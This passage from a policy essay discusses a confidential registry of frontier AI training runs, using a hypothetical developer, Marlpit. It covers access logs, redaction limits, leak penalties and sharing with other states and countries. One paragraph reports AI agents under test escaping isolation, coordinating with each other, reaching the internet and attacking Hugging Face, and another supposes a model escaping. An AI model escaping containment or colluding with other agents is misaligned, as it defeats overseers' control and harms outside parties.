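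Immigration officials might be just as interested in an AI registry if it named everyone with access to a model's weights. Tax inspectors might want to know what Marlpit spent on chips, and a trade ministry might be tempted to pass a foreign developer's plans to a domestic company. The law should forbid secondary uses it does not list, and should protect the registry's budget from any agency that wants to get around the ban.

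The EU's *Transparency Chapter* has a sensible procedure for officials who want to see more of an entry. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only the items strictly necessary for the officials' tasks at that time. An export-control officer investigating copies of Marl-1 could then learn who holds them without receiving the monitoring plan. Emergencies need an exception. If a developer reports that a model has escaped, registry staff should be able to telephone the cyber agency first and write down their reasons afterwards.

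Nobody can enforce these limits without a log of who opened which field, when and why. A registry with twenty runs a year would produce a log that an auditor could check in an hour or two a week, whereas logs in large databases tend to go unread. Marlpit should be able to see who has read its filing, but only after a delay, so that it doesn't learn of an investigation from the log.

Marlpit will sometimes want to withhold a fact that the table makes public. New York leaves redactions to the developer, but a registry's staff could check them, since staff hold the exact version of most of the public facts and can ask the cyber agency about the site and its security. Marlpit should have to give a reason for withholding each field and say how long that reason will apply. The risk of sabotage is a good reason to withhold the exact date, 1 March, but a poor reason to withhold "first quarter". Staff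 should publish the uncontested fields while they decide, so that a slow decision doesn't keep the whole entry from the public.

Secrecy should end when the reason for it does:

- **Dates.** Nobody can interrupt a run that has finished, and after the release on 1 September rivals no longer need the dates to guess when the model is coming. The exact dates could appear that day.
- **Compute.** The figure could follow a year or so later, when it would tell rivals less about what Marlpit is doing now.
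- **Location and security.** These should stay closed for as long as the site holds valuable weights or uses the same defences.
- **Dangerous test results.** Anything that would help someone make a weapon may have to stay secret for good.

If the law sets these dates in advance, Marlpit knows them when it files, and publication breaks no promise.

A reporter may object when staff refuse a request, and Marlpit may object when they decide to publish. Both should be able to appeal to a reviewer outside the registry who can read the withheld text. The reviewer has to be quick, and two weeks seems about right. Some European countries have taken months to answer requests for company-ownership records, and a ninety-day run would be over by then. Marlpit's contested field would stay closed during the review, since publication can't be undone.

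Penalties for leaks should depend on who leaks and why. An official who sells Marlpit's dates to a rival should be prosecuted, but one who tells a legislative committee that the registry ignored a dangerous test result should have legal protection. For researchers, the threat of losing access may be enough, because their work depends on it. A deposit from their institutions could also help. Kolt and colleagues suggest a similar deposit for developers, who would pay it on joining a voluntary reporting scheme and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

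The database itself will attract thieves, because a single copy of every developer's dates, addresses and defences would be more useful to a spy than most of the companies' own files. The first quality Kolt and colleagues look for in a government recipient is the ability to protect highly sensitive information, which they say governments will have to build up. One precaution is to split the filing, so that the registry holds the dates and the cyber agency holds the address and security details. Another is to leave the most sensitive documents with the developer until an official needs them, as the EU's code does. That protects the documents well, but officials can't ask about a run they haven't heard of, so the registry must still hold the basic facts.

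### Sharing with other states

A model trained in one state can cause trouble in all the others. Narayan's proposal to share New York's confidential safety reports begins with July's break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased model, with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and then coordinated the attack.

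Narayan proposes sending reports about risks and incidents to other states over a platform that financial regulators already use. This suits New York, whose AI office is part of its financial regulator. The proposal doesn't cover registration forms or start dates, but the same platform could carry a registry entry.

Under the purpose test, what another state should see depends partly on whether it has a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) names California, New York and Illinois as the states that do. California already receives similar reports directly from developers, so its officials would mainly use New York's copy to check that Marlpit had told both states the same thing. California could also share its reports with New York, since KPMG (2026) notes that California's attorney general may pass on incident reports too. A state with no such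 law probably has nobody whose job is to question Marlpit. Its hospitals may still need a warning, but New York could send a single paragraph and withhold the report.

A report that New York shares with another state may not stay confidential. New York's exemption protects the report from requests under New York's public-records law, but the other state's copy would come under that state's law, which might have no such exemption. Campaigners used a gap of this kind in Texas to uncover the unreported infection at Texas A&M. That disclosure did some good, but a legislature shouldn't leave publication to chance. New York could send reports only to states that can legally protect them, or remove the fields that a recipient doesn't need.

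A shared platform also gives an outsider one place to apply pressure, as the states allege happened with the drivers' database. Before uploading anything, New York should settle who can order the platform's operator to hand over a report. President Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), so federal officials may soon have less need to request reports from the operator.

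### Sharing with other countries

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the official reason was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

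Access returned in October after a 17-day interruption. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) relays a report that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (not the author of the New York proposal), had privately lobbied for its return. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted, because it relies on companies' goodwill and has no legal power to make them share.

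That dispute was about models, which attackers can use to break into computers. A government has less reason to withhold a registry entry, because a detail such as a start date doesn't give an attacker that ability. The most likely exception is the forecast of Marl-1's hacking ability. The US government might well want to repair its own systems before telling anyone else that a model will soon be able to find their flaws.

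A delay in sharing an entry also does less harm than a delay in sharing a finished model, because the entry arrives much earlier. If Marlpit filed on 1 February and US officials kept the entry to themselves for 17 days, British officials would have it on 18 February, before the run began and more than six months before the release. With a finished model, a 17-day delay could take up most of the time available for testing.

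Britain could avoid depending on Washington by requiring companies that sell models in Britain to file directly with a British registry. The White House could still ask those companies not to, and they would have to disobey one of the two governments. An agreement between the governments would be safer, provided it listed the fields to share and the longest permitted delay. It would work best for fields that neither side has much reason to fight over, such as names and quarters.

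The agreement would also have to cover whether Britain may pass an entry on to others. On 13 October, Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes a stronger focus on sharing information about the risks and capabilities of frontier AI. If Britain held Marlpit's entry, Canadian officials might reasonably expect to hear about it. Intelligence services usually require the recipient to ask the original source before passing anything on. Without that rule, entries shared under a US law that allowed sharing with one ally could reach countries that Congress had never considered.
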